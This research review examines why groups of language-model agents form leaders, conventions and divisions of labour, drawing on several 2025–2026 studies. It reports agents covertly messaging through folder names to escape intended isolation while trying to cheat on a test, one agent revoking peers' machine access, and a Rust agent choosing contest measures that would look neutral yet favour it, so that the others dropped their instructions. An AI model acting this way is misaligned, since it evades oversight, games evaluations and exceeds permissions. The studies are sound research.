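# Why groups of language-model agents form leaders, committees and divisions of labour, and whether human text explains it

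## Language-model agents and what counts as spontaneous organisation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, whose text can trigger actions such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. Many agents now work in groups on a shared job, and the groups sometimes organise themselves. One agent may start to direct the rest, or the agents may divide up the work, vote, set rules or take turns. The people who built the group sometimes asked for this and sometimes didn't. One explanation is that the models picked up these habits from the human writing they were trained on.

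Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe a run in which one agent began directing the others without being asked. Five copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, had twelve hours to locate the hidden source of a groundwater contamination. Each answer was a set of nine numbers, which an automatic judge scored out of 100. The copies shared a forum and had no assigned roles. About an hour and a half in, agent 4 found a region of good answers. Eight minutes later agent 2 thanked it on the forum, told the team which settings to hold fixed, took some directions of search for itself and corrected agent 1's plan. Because each agent could submit only once every two minutes, agent 2 then listed the next answers to try and assigned each one to a teammate, and the teammates tried them. It continued this way for five hours. Such runs are rare. Among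 707 forum runs of the same model, Wang and colleagues found five in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout.

### What an agent is, and what reaches it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as language models using tools in a loop. The loop is ordinary software, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a record of everything so far. The model writes the next step, perhaps a command to test an answer. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever an agent appears to remember is in the text that the harness gives it again or in a file that it can open. The text a model has in front of it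 when it produces its next output is called its context.

The model comes out of two stages of training. Pretraining is the first and largest. The model works through a vast body of mostly human writing, trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books, papers and program code, and at each point it shifts towards giving a higher probability to the token that really came next. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity that this training maximises as

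L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are what the model may look at, and Θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, of which the largest models have over a trillion. After the words "all in favour, motion", a well-trained model gives "carried" a high probability and "fried" almost none. Nothing in the formula mentions meetings. The model gets better at the minutes of meetings because the training text contains them.

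A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Post-training, meaning all later training, turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect ratings of its answers, from people or from a stronger model, and train it towards answers that rate well. They reward it for completing tasks too.

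Five copies of one model share all of this. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, scaffolding (the software and instructions around the model) and underlying model. The agents in the groundwater team had the same model and scaffolding, so they could differ only through chance in their outputs and through their contexts, which diverged as each agent ran its own trials.

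Those contexts are separate. When agent 2 posts to the forum, the post is stored as text and has no effect on agent 4 until agent 4 issues a command to read it. The words then enter agent 4's context, next to its instructions and its own results, and influence what its model writes. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents had private workspaces and histories, and a message board whose posts they saw only if they chose to look. In groups of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 where all five agents had identical tasks and a generous allowance of test queries, the agents posted results but no peer opened any of them.

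An order from one agent therefore cannot by itself make another agent comply. Agent 2 could not block agent 4's submissions. It could only write "stand by" where agent 4 would read it, and agent 4 stood by because that is how its model continued a context containing those words. Authority among agents consists of text and learned responses to it, which is why training matters so much to the question.

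### Four forms to look for in a transcript

Words like "leader" and "committee" come from human groups and are easy to apply loosely. Each therefore needs a definition that an observer can check against the transcript, which is the full record of what the agents wrote, read and did.

A leader is an agent whose proposals and assignments the others follow more than they follow one another's. In the groundwater run, agent 2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions addressed to a named teammate. That count alone doesn't show whether the teammates followed them, but the forum logged who opened each post and the judge logged every submission, so Wang and colleagues could trace an assignment from post to submission. Agent 3 opened the post that gave it a trial answer, announced within a minute that it was running that answer, and submitted it to the judge about three minutes after opening the post. *Silo-Bench*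 (2026), a benchmark of coordination among agents that each hold part of the data, defines an emergent leader as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. This test is quicker and easy to apply to a large number of runs, but it would also pick out an agent to which the others merely send their data, whether or not they follow its proposals.

Division of labour is a lasting difference in what agents do. An observer can detect it by ignoring what the agents call themselves, listing the files each one edited or the settings each one tested, and checking whether the agents still differ in the same way some hours later. A committee is a set of agents that decides jointly by discussion, vote or veto. The evidence for one is a proposal, replies from more than one agent and a result, followed by actions that respect the result, including actions by agents that had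 argued against it. A queue is a shared rule about whose turn it is to speak, act or use a resource. The evidence for one is that the agents announce an order and the timestamps show they then kept to it.

### Degrees of spontaneity

Spontaneous organisation is organisation that the set-up neither assigns nor asks for. The set-up is everything the experimenter supplies: prompts, personas, tools, communication channels and turn order. Every experimenter supplies something, so spontaneity comes in degrees. Four degrees cover most of the research. The examples in this table are invented.

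| What the set-up supplies | Example |
|---|---|
| Roles, assigned by the designer | "You are the project manager. The other four agents report to you." |
| An invitation to organise | "Form teams and settle among yourselves who does what." |
| Institutions, supplied as tools | The prompt is silent on decisions, but every agent has a button that opens a vote. |
| Nothing but a channel | "A message board is available." |

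In many well-known systems, the designers assign the roles. MetaGPT gives its agents software-engineering jobs and ChatDev simulates a software company, both through detailed prompts. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) contrasts these systems with experiments that leave roles open. A planner agent in such a system plans because its designer gave it that role. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a planner, an executor and a reviewer built to write code together are not a society, because none of them has an objective apart from the common product.

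Anthropic compared assigned and invited organisation by giving swarms of agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In its prompts, it told some swarms simply to form teams and work with each other, told others which teams to form, and in a third version made one agent CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference to the games, which were all bad, but this result leaves open whether the swarms with the loosest prompt arrived at a structure anything like the one under a CEO. Whether agents organise is also a separate question from whether organising helps them. Agent 2's team was orderly but finished fourth of the ten five-agent teams on its task.

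An institution can also be compulsory. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a system for teams of robots that run on language models, has a built-in election. Each robot proposes a plan and gives a campaign speech, then all of them vote, and a referee model picks the winner if repeated rounds fail to produce one. Researchers can learn whom the robots choose and why, but they can't infer anything about the robots from the existence of a leader, because the procedure always produces one. They can learn more from a voting button that agents may ignore, because the agents choose whether to press it.

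Eichhorn and colleagues gave agents little more than a communication channel. Their prompt told agents that a shared message board was available and named the two commands for using it, but did not mention other agents or suggest posting. Even this limited prompting mattered. When the experimenters removed the board and left only an empty shared folder, which the prompt did not mention, no agent tried to communicate. When the folder contained one request for data, signed by a fictitious agent, several models began to exchange messages and files.

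The note that introduced the forum in the groundwater experiment described agents as "independently attacking this exact task", but it also mentioned teammates. It included a request for posts about clear wins and clear failures, and advice to look through the post titles before each new experiment. The prompt therefore partly explains why agents reported their results, but it contained nothing about the assignments, the holds or the queue.

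Agents have occasionally gone past the end of this scale by creating the communication channel themselves. In July 2026, during evaluations at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software packages where each could create folders. The other agents could see the folder names, so they wrote their messages as folder names. Eichhorn and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that some of those with the same task formed teams.

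### Label and conduct

Language models can easily invent names for roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), eight agents chose their own roles and produced 5,006 different ones. Much of that figure presumably reflects different wording rather than different kinds of work. Similarly, an agent that signs its posts as coordinator may coordinate nothing if no other agent opens the posts or changes its plans after reading them.

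Wang and colleagues could check one label against what the agents did, and found that the label alone overstated how well teams coordinated. On the groundwater task, agents often wrote CLAIM before trying an answer, so that no teammate would try the same one. A plain search for the word also finds posts complaining that another agent's claim was wrong, so the researchers read samples of the matches, narrowed the search, and credited a team with the habit only when at least three posts by at least two agents showed it. By that standard, 86 per cent of the teams on this task reserved answers. In the two runs where the researchers could match each claim to the judge's log, only 43 per cent of claims named an untried answer that the claimer then tried within two minutes. A third named an answer that a teammate had already tried minutes earlier.

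Agents may also settle into distinct roles without mentioning them, and a search for job titles will then miss those roles.

### Measuring group structure without reading the messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, offers a test for that situation. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game in which they could not talk. Each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. After every round, the agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They did not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

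Identical behaviour usually fails in this game because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. If all ten agents search by halving the range, they all guess 25 and then all guess 12, and the sum drops from 250 to 120. To reach a target of 137, they have to guess differently, for example with seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

The test rests on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Riedl took the group's error in round t (the sum minus the target) as Vₜ, and agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target as Xₖ,ₜ. The question is whether the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate deviations do:

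S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

If S is above zero, the group as a whole carries more information about its own future than the sum of what its members carry individually. The score can still miss real structure. If ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so S may fall below zero even when the group works together.

A companion measure takes pairs of agents and breaks down the information that their current guesses give about their next ones. Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe three parts in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*: unique information comes from one agent alone, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information comes only from both together. For example, whether two tossed coins match is synergistic information, because neither coin shows it alone. Perfect clones that act identically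 can provide only redundant information, because the second adds nothing to the first. Synergy therefore requires agents that differ in some way.

Scores like these can arise by chance or from a drift that all agents share, so Riedl compared them with scrambled data. Shuffling the guesses among agents within each round breaks the link between each agent and its guesses but preserves the round's total. Shifting the agents' sequences in time preserves the order of each agent's guesses but breaks the alignment between agents. Riedl also used a separate regression to test whether particular agents guessed consistently high or low, the closest thing to a role in this game.

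The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Plain groups got the rules and advice to use binary search. In persona groups, each agent also had an invented biography. The third condition added an instruction to think through what the others might guess. Pooled over groups, both measures indicated synergy in the plain condition, but the current guesses of any three agents barely predicted the group's next error. Biographies made the agents differ in stable ways. Agents both differed and worked toward a common goal only with the added instruction, and in that condition the guesses of three agents did predict the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the two in combination did (p = 0.014).

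The decisive prompt told agents to consider "what roles other agents might be playing" and to adapt to complement the group, which counts as organisation by invitation on the scale above. Riedl attributes the differences between agents in the plain condition to noise and passing drift.

These results all come from one game, and the statistics also call for some caution. On the score S, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups reached significance at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would give, so the evidence comes from the pooled groups and is weak for any one of them. Results on the pairwise measure depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and compared them with simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, every group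 except those showed it. Three other models from 2024 and 2025 gave broadly similar results in the main tests, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

Within those limits, the test can detect dependence between agents that never exchange messages, which reading transcripts cannot. It cannot show which agent leads or whether a vote constrained what any agent did. Showing either requires matching messages to actions, as in the case of agent 2.

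### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for cases in which agents organise in practice as well as in name. The inheritance argument is that agents organise this way because pretraining taught them human patterns of communication and institutions. The task-demand explanation is that any capable group facing the same work would organise in much the same way, whatever it had read. The third explanation is post-training, in which developers reward models for following instructions, cooperating and completing tasks.

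## How one agent comes to lead the others

All three explanations assume that the agents communicate. An agent cannot lead peers that never open its messages, and many set-ups don't require agents to send or open any. We therefore first need to explain why agents communicate when nobody has told them to.

### Choosing to communicate

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested agents that had no reason to think other agents were present. Each run used four copies of one model. Each copy got a short arithmetic task and access to a store shared by all four, where it could save results under names it chose and look them up later. The prompt described the store as attached to the agent's workspace and never mentioned other agents.

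Two of the four agents could finish their tasks alone. The other two each held half of a single problem. In one run, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and agent 2 had to do the same for 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Unless it guessed correctly, an agent could get the answer only by finding the missing half in the store.

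In that run, all four agents checked the store within eight seconds of one another, found it empty, and each saved its own result. Agents 0 and 2 checked again, saw entries they had not made, read the missing halves and submitted 1,326.

Models differed greatly in how often this happened. The table shows the number of runs in which any agent read another agent's entry, and the number in which both partners gave the right answer.

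| Model | An agent read another's entry | Both partners were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

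A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system, and found a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra again made contact in 50 of 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in only 4 of 50. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate was 28 percentage points lower than in the original experiment, and GPT-5.4 lost nearly all its runs to invalid replies. In a follow-up, both researchers kept the same interface but gave each agent a private store. Joint success fell from 49 and 47 of 50 runs to none.

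Contact between the agents depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt, which told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, GPT-6 Astra's contacts fell from 50 runs in 50 to 1 in 50, in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked in the store at the start, but their partners had not written anything yet, and they almost never looked again. Nobody asked these agents to communicate, but the prompt did tell them to take the second look that put them in contact. The rest of the wording mattered too. With the second researcher's own prompts, which also asked for a second look, GPT-6 Astra made contact in 41 runs out of 50, and both partners succeeded in only 13.

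These results show that agents find and use what others leave behind, but not that any agent wrote an entry for another to read. In the run described above, the two agents with self-contained tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer replaced the first. When Agent 1, which had saved 52, read the entry, it found 77, noted that the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52. The researchers' measure counts this as one agent reading another's entry.

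Eichhorn and colleagues looked at deliberate messages, using the optional message board described in the previous section. They tested 13 models from five developers, in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and could test each function at only a limited number of points. Its score depended on its own predictions alone:

s = 1 / (1 + MSE)

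where MSE is the average squared error. Perfect predictions score 1, and always answering zero scores 0.5. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions and eight tests for each, though nobody told them that the functions were the same. If they discovered this and chose different points, they could pool 40 results per function instead of having eight each.

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Luna sent no messages per run, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7, GPT-6.1 Sol about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 35. Google's Gemini 4 Argon sent about 29. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 sent about 5, and its Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 sent none. Models that did better alone tended to send more messages, but ability does not fully explain the differences. Argon did only slightly better alone than Fable but sent about six times as many. In the shared-store experiment, Anthropic's lower-tier Haiku made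 contact in every run, while its higher-tier Sonnet almost never did.

With the board, Argon's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, Sol's rose by 0.113 and Astra's by 0.104. The other models gained little or nothing, including some that posted on it.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested whether agents communicate more when learning alone is hard and when their peers face the same problems, as research on how people learn from one another predicts. The prediction about shared problems held up. They varied the overlap for five models, and four posted more when the agents had functions in common. The fifth, Luna, never posted. The prediction about difficulty held only in part. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer tests, but Sol and Astra posted most with an intermediate allowance of eight or sixteen tests.

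The overlap effect came almost entirely from what agents did after reading the board. With sixteen tests per function, Sol's agents made about 3.5 posts per run before they had read any peer's message, whether or not their functions overlapped. After reading one, they made 7.7 more posts per run if they had no functions in common and 31.8 more if they had all of them in common. Agents seem to have posted first without knowing whether anyone could use the information, and continued when they found that someone could. People behave similarly, but so would any sensible learner short of data, which makes the resemblance weak evidence that the agents got the habit from human text.

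In a small informal experiment described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats gave GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder and no task. The agents quickly worked out that they were in the same space, but the prompt had told them to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" in the folder, which was close to an invitation to communicate.

### What sets one copy apart

Contact between agents makes a leader possible but does not determine which agent it will be. When the agents are copies of one model, it is puzzling that one comes to lead, because copies tend to do the same thing. Anthropic calls agents "low variance". In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 created project branches with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story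 "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that could communicate still made similar choices. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

No leader could emerge in a group whose agents were exactly alike and in exactly the same situation. Suppose five agents had the same instructions, used no randomness and received the same inputs at the same times. They would always produce the same outputs, so if one offered to coordinate, all five would offer at the same time, and none would be left to follow.

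Real agents avoid this because their outputs are partly random and their contexts diverge. Twelve of Anthropic's 30 agents did not choose the popular branch name. A small difference in timing is enough to start the divergence. For example, one agent may read the board just before a post appears and another just after. The difference can then grow, because each agent's next step depends on everything in its context.

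Similar timing can also prevent any contact, because copies that all check for messages at the start find none. This happened to GPT-6 Astra when its prompt no longer asked it to check again, and Eichhorn and colleagues describe something similar with Fable 5.1. In most Fable runs, the agents checked an empty board, solved their problems alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help anyone. A group of copies may therefore need a chance difference in timing, or an instruction to check again, before any of them can influence the rest.

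### From a proposal to an accepted plan

In the groundwater run, agent 4 found the region of good answers, but agent 2 became the leader. Agent 2 turned the discovery into instructions for particular teammates, which any agent that had read agent 4's post could have done.

A proposal can only direct work not yet done, so it has to come early. Eichhorn and colleagues compared a run of GPT-6 Astra with a run of Gemini 4 Argon on the same problems, with eight tests per function. The Astra agents first shared results after seven of their eight tests, with little left to plan. The Argon agents planned before testing. After a post that read "please HOLD your queries", they waited for the results of some first tests and then chose test points that complemented those results. Argon agents also built on one another's models. In one case an agent proposed which inputs interacted, two others modelled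 those interactions, and another combined their work with the pooled results.

Eichhorn and colleagues had a language model label each part of each message by its purpose. It labelled 18 per cent of the parts of Argon's messages as directives, against 9 per cent for Astra and 8 per cent for Sol. Argon's messages also contained more proposals and acceptances, while the two OpenAI models more often asked for information and committed to future work. From a close reading of a few runs, the researchers suggest that early planning may be why Argon gained so much more from the board. They don't report whether one agent in each group wrote most of the directives, so their figures show agents giving and accepting direction, but not that any group had a single leader.

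Agents can also ignore a proposal. In the version of the experiment where a request for data was in a shared folder, 149 of 150 Luna agents came across the request and none of them wrote a message. Some Fable agents described it in their reasoning as irrelevant to their assignment or potentially untrustworthy. In a group with no functions in common, one Sol agent replied to a proposal to pool results by reporting that the values did not match, then finished its own work without posting again. In these cases at least, agents seem to have judged a proposal by how much it would help with their own tasks.

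Copies of one model gain unusually much from accepting a plan, because without one they are likely to choose the same branch name and try the same answers. Even a mediocre plan saves work if it gives each of them something different to do. It hardly matters which agent wrote the plan, as long as they all follow it. This gives an early proposal an advantage over a later and better one, because once several agents have begun to act on it, they would lose work by switching.

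An agent can also get its way without the others' acceptance. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access to the machine. That agent had control but was not a leader in the sense used here, because the others did not follow it. With Anthropic's Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of them, the agents held a contest to decide which version was fastest. In one, the agent working in Rust got its way through a proposal that the others accepted. It considered which measures would look neutral to them and still favour Rust. The others agreed to the contest, lost it and gave up the project, against their original instructions.

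An accepted plan can outlast the agents that agreed to it if it stays on a message board. An agent that arrives a day later reads the assignments, replies and results all at once. It never encounters the plan while it is still undecided, so it may treat the plan as settled. Experiments in which five agents start together can show little of this effect, but the message board of July 2026 received newcomers for days.

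### The message board of July 2026

These agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were trying to cheat on a test. The main source on how they organised is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode. Roughly 1,200 agents posted about 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 90 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model.

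The board's founder opened it with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that the new agent could "take over research". The new agent saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

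METR estimates that the successor wrote about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when it had become less active and other coordinators more active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments it gave them. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

The agents also developed rules for shared files and equipment, with the keywords HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from a backup. The owner later thanked the teammate. Other cases went badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. The agents sometimes fell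 into open conflict.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the episode. They warn that these agents may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination" of what happened. They also call the estimates of the successor's share uncertain, because they combine two ways of identifying an assignment. The message count is fairly reliable, but the findings about how well the rules worked and how far agents followed each other's instructions depend much more on the AI analysis.

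### What later arrivals took as settled

The board's personal mailboxes show how one arrangement became a convention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but no agent ever posted in the folder. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long. A teammate used that mailbox and then made its own. Later, an agent inspected another mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and copied it. The copy eventually held 124 entries.

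Agents did not always adopt the arrangement that came first. The first mailbox stayed empty. Other agents had begun using a different board about five hours before the founder's, but far fewer messages ended up there. A newcomer was more likely to copy an arrangement that it could see others using.

Newcomers were also unusually good at picking up where others had left off. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that were too terse for an outsider, and suggests this may be because copies of one model, working on similar tasks, already shared much of the background needed. The similarity that leads copies to duplicate one another's work may therefore also make it easy for one of them to direct the rest. Newcomers often joined an existing line of work, which the agents called a "lane", without much reasoning about whether this would help with their own task.

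The leaders' positions were less stable than the conventions. On 11 July, most of the board turned to a new project, and several other agents took over the coordination. The successor sent some assignments for the new project but was not a main coordinator. One of the new coordinators became important soon after achieving a result that many others were trying for.

Most agents seem to have joined that project for their own reasons rather than because a leader sent them. METR had its AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each agent. Ninety-seven hoped to learn about the scoring of their test or gain access to it, while 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, many of the agents might have joined without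 any coordinator.

Some agents also put the group's plans ahead of their own interests. One agreed to run an experiment that was likely to ruin its chances on its own task, reasoning "We should obey collective". It later tried to delay for two hours, but another agent urged it to keep its commitment. It appears to have given in, although METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

### Who leads, and why anyone does

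It is possible to explain why a particular agent came to lead without explaining why the group had a leader. Suppose that each of n copies has the same chance p of proposing a plan for the group before it has read anyone else's. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 5 per cent chance of proposing a plan, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent in a group of five and 79 per cent in a group of thirty. Among 1,200 agents it is practically certain, and about 60 of them would propose one. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation ignores everything that happens after the first proposal. Which copy proposes first is a matter of luck, but whether a group is likely to get a leader depends on its size, how inclined the model is to propose plans and how readily it accepts them.

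In the essay *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, the blogger Policy Tensor (2026) asks how a hierarchy could arise in July among "virtually identical agents", and argues that it grew through a "historical, path-dependent process". The work of earlier agents shaped the situation that later agents found, and differences between agents accumulated from there. Natural selection, which gave social insects their divisions of labour, does not explain the hierarchy because the agents did not reproduce. The agents also started with almost no structure, unlike large human societies, which had to absorb or suppress older structures between the individual and the whole.

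METR's findings support much of this. The successor began with the founder's notes, mailboxes spread by copying, and the agent that restored the missing file looked for a precedent before acting. But Policy Tensor goes too far in calling the successor identical to the founder for practical purposes. The two had the same task, but the successor had a much larger budget left, and the founder mentioned that budget when it decided to share its notes. The claim that the successor led the whole swarm from then on is also hard to reconcile with its share of assignments, which by METR's estimate was never much above a fifth and soon fell.

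Policy Tensor calls the outcome a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader who relies on personal influence and holds no formal office. The term fits an agent that could not compel others, but it fits the handover less well, because a big man normally has to build his own following and the successor received a head start from the founder. The essay's point about selection also needs a qualification. There was no selection among agents that reproduced, but something like selection occurred among conventions, since agents copied some and ignored others.

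The group's history can explain the assignments and precedents that a newcomer found on the board, but not why the newcomer was ready to carry out an assignment from an agent it had never encountered. The agents must have brought that readiness with them, from pretraining, post-training or a general ability to see that cooperation would be worthwhile. Policy Tensor writes that the agents were not trained to accept a self-appointed leader, although a researcher told METR that they had received some training in collaborating with other agents.

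The July episode happened only once, so nobody knows whether a second run would have produced the same leader, a different one or none. Teams with one lasting leader were rare in the groundwater experiment, which is a reason for caution. Experimenters could learn why one copy rather than another becomes the leader by starting copies at different times or giving one of them a larger budget. Eichhorn and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same budget and list unequal budgets as something still to test. To learn why groups have leaders at all, experimenters would have to change something that all the copies share, such as the model, its training or the task.

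## Division of labour among near-identical agents

People benefit from specialising because they differ in talent, improve at what they practise, and lose time when they change trades. Copies of one model start with the same skills, and practice does not improve the model because its weights stay fixed while the agents work. According to Dochkina, an agent also loses nothing by switching from architect to analyst. A lasting division of labour among copies is therefore odd.

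### What copies can gain by specialising

The remaining gains come mostly from context. An agent that has just read part of a program can start work on it, while any other agent would have to read it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has five modules with five bugs each, and that it takes 50,000 tokens to read a module and 10,000 to fix a bug. Five agents that keep to one module each use 250,000 tokens in total on reading. If each agent instead fixes one bug in every module, the fixes take the same number of tokens but the reading takes 1.25 million.

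Anthropic observes that for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it", so an agent that understands a module may as well repair it rather than explain it to another agent. But an operator can copy an agent together with its context, so this kind of expertise never becomes scarce in the way a surgeon's does.

Tools and notes have a similar effect. An agent that has written a script for one kind of job can do the next such job with less work than the others, at least until it shares the script. Newcomers to the July 2026 message board joined teams whose notes were already there.

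Even agents with no special knowledge gain from avoiding duplicated work. If ten agents each pick one of ten equally promising files at random, they cover on average

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

files. A rule that gives each agent its own file covers all ten. Copies often do worse than random choice, because they tend to pick the same thing.

If these are the gains, a division of labour among copies should last as long as the contexts, notes or tools that support it, and disappear when every task starts from a blank context. Developers can also use rewards to teach agents separate roles, but that changes the models themselves. Any capable group would split up a search, so agents doing so is weak evidence for the inheritance argument. It would be better evidence if agents took on human job titles even where the titles saved no work.

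### Eight agents and 5,006 role names

Dochkina's experiment of March 2026 produced many titles. It consisted of about 25,000 task runs with eight models, in groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic office work, ranging from a security review of a software interface to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief. Another language model gave each answer separate marks from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the sum of these marks divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

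The groups worked under eight protocols, or sets of rules about who decides what and when. Dochkina reports detailed results for four of them and leaves the other four, which imitate biological coordination, to a later paper. The scores below come from a pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini.

| Protocol | How the agents get their roles | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out. | 0.724 |
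| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to all the others, which then work in parallel. | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the role they intend to take, then all make a final choice. | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at the same moment, with a record of roles from earlier tasks. | 0.503 |

Dochkina does not print the prompts, but promises to release them once a journal or conference accepts the paper. The protocols still show that the agents did not come up with the idea of having roles. In all of them except Coordinator, choosing a role was part of the procedure for every task.

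Groups of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and groups of 64 produced 5,010. If the names reflected how finely the agents divided the work, the larger groups should have produced many more. The total probably depends on the number of tasks and on how freely the agents could vary the wording. Of the names, 54 per cent appeared only once.

Dochkina also measured whether agents kept the same role from one task to the next, and found almost no stability. In ten tasks, 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on 115 roles. These agents had no lasting division of labour, but they may still have divided the work within each task, since an agent that reads another agent's finished security analysis has good reason to write about something else. Researchers would have to compare the agents' texts to find out, because a count of role names does not show whether the work differed.

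Blank contexts would lead us to expect this lack of stable roles, since an agent that had been the security architect on one task was no better prepared than its colleagues to take that role on the next. In a separate series of runs, the simulation gave agents skill profiles that changed with experience and assigned subtasks by competence. Roles then became stable, scoring 0.750 with 4 agents and 0.906 with 64, but the assignment rule explains this stability. The figures also need some caution, because Dochkina elsewhere gives 75 and 91 per cent for the same group sizes as the share of roles that were unique, which is a different quantity.

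Agents could also decline to take part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 per cent of the time, and in groups of 256 copies of GPT-4.1-mini about 45 per cent of the agents sat out. Dochkina interprets this as agents judging their own competence. A simpler explanation for the largest groups is that they worked on the easiest tasks, with three to five steps in a single field, so most of the 256 agents would have had little to add. Groups of 256 scored 0.967 and cost 4.6 times as much as groups of 64, which scored 0.964.

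The paper describes the groups as forming shallow hierarchies of at most two management layers. It bases this on the longest chain of agents that depended on one another, which grew from 1 with 4 agents to 2 with 64. This measure also rose from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest, although it was lowest, at 1.06, on the second-easiest. These figures do not show that any agent managed the others, because an agent can build on another agent's draft without following its instructions.

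### Whether choosing their own roles helped

The main comparison of quality used 16 agents on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning the overhaul of a company's security. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups working in a fixed order scored 0.875, which is 14 per cent higher than the 0.767 scored by groups under a coordinator, or about 1.7 points more on a 16-point scale. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, two models with downloadable weights, groups working in a fixed order scored about 12 per cent higher.

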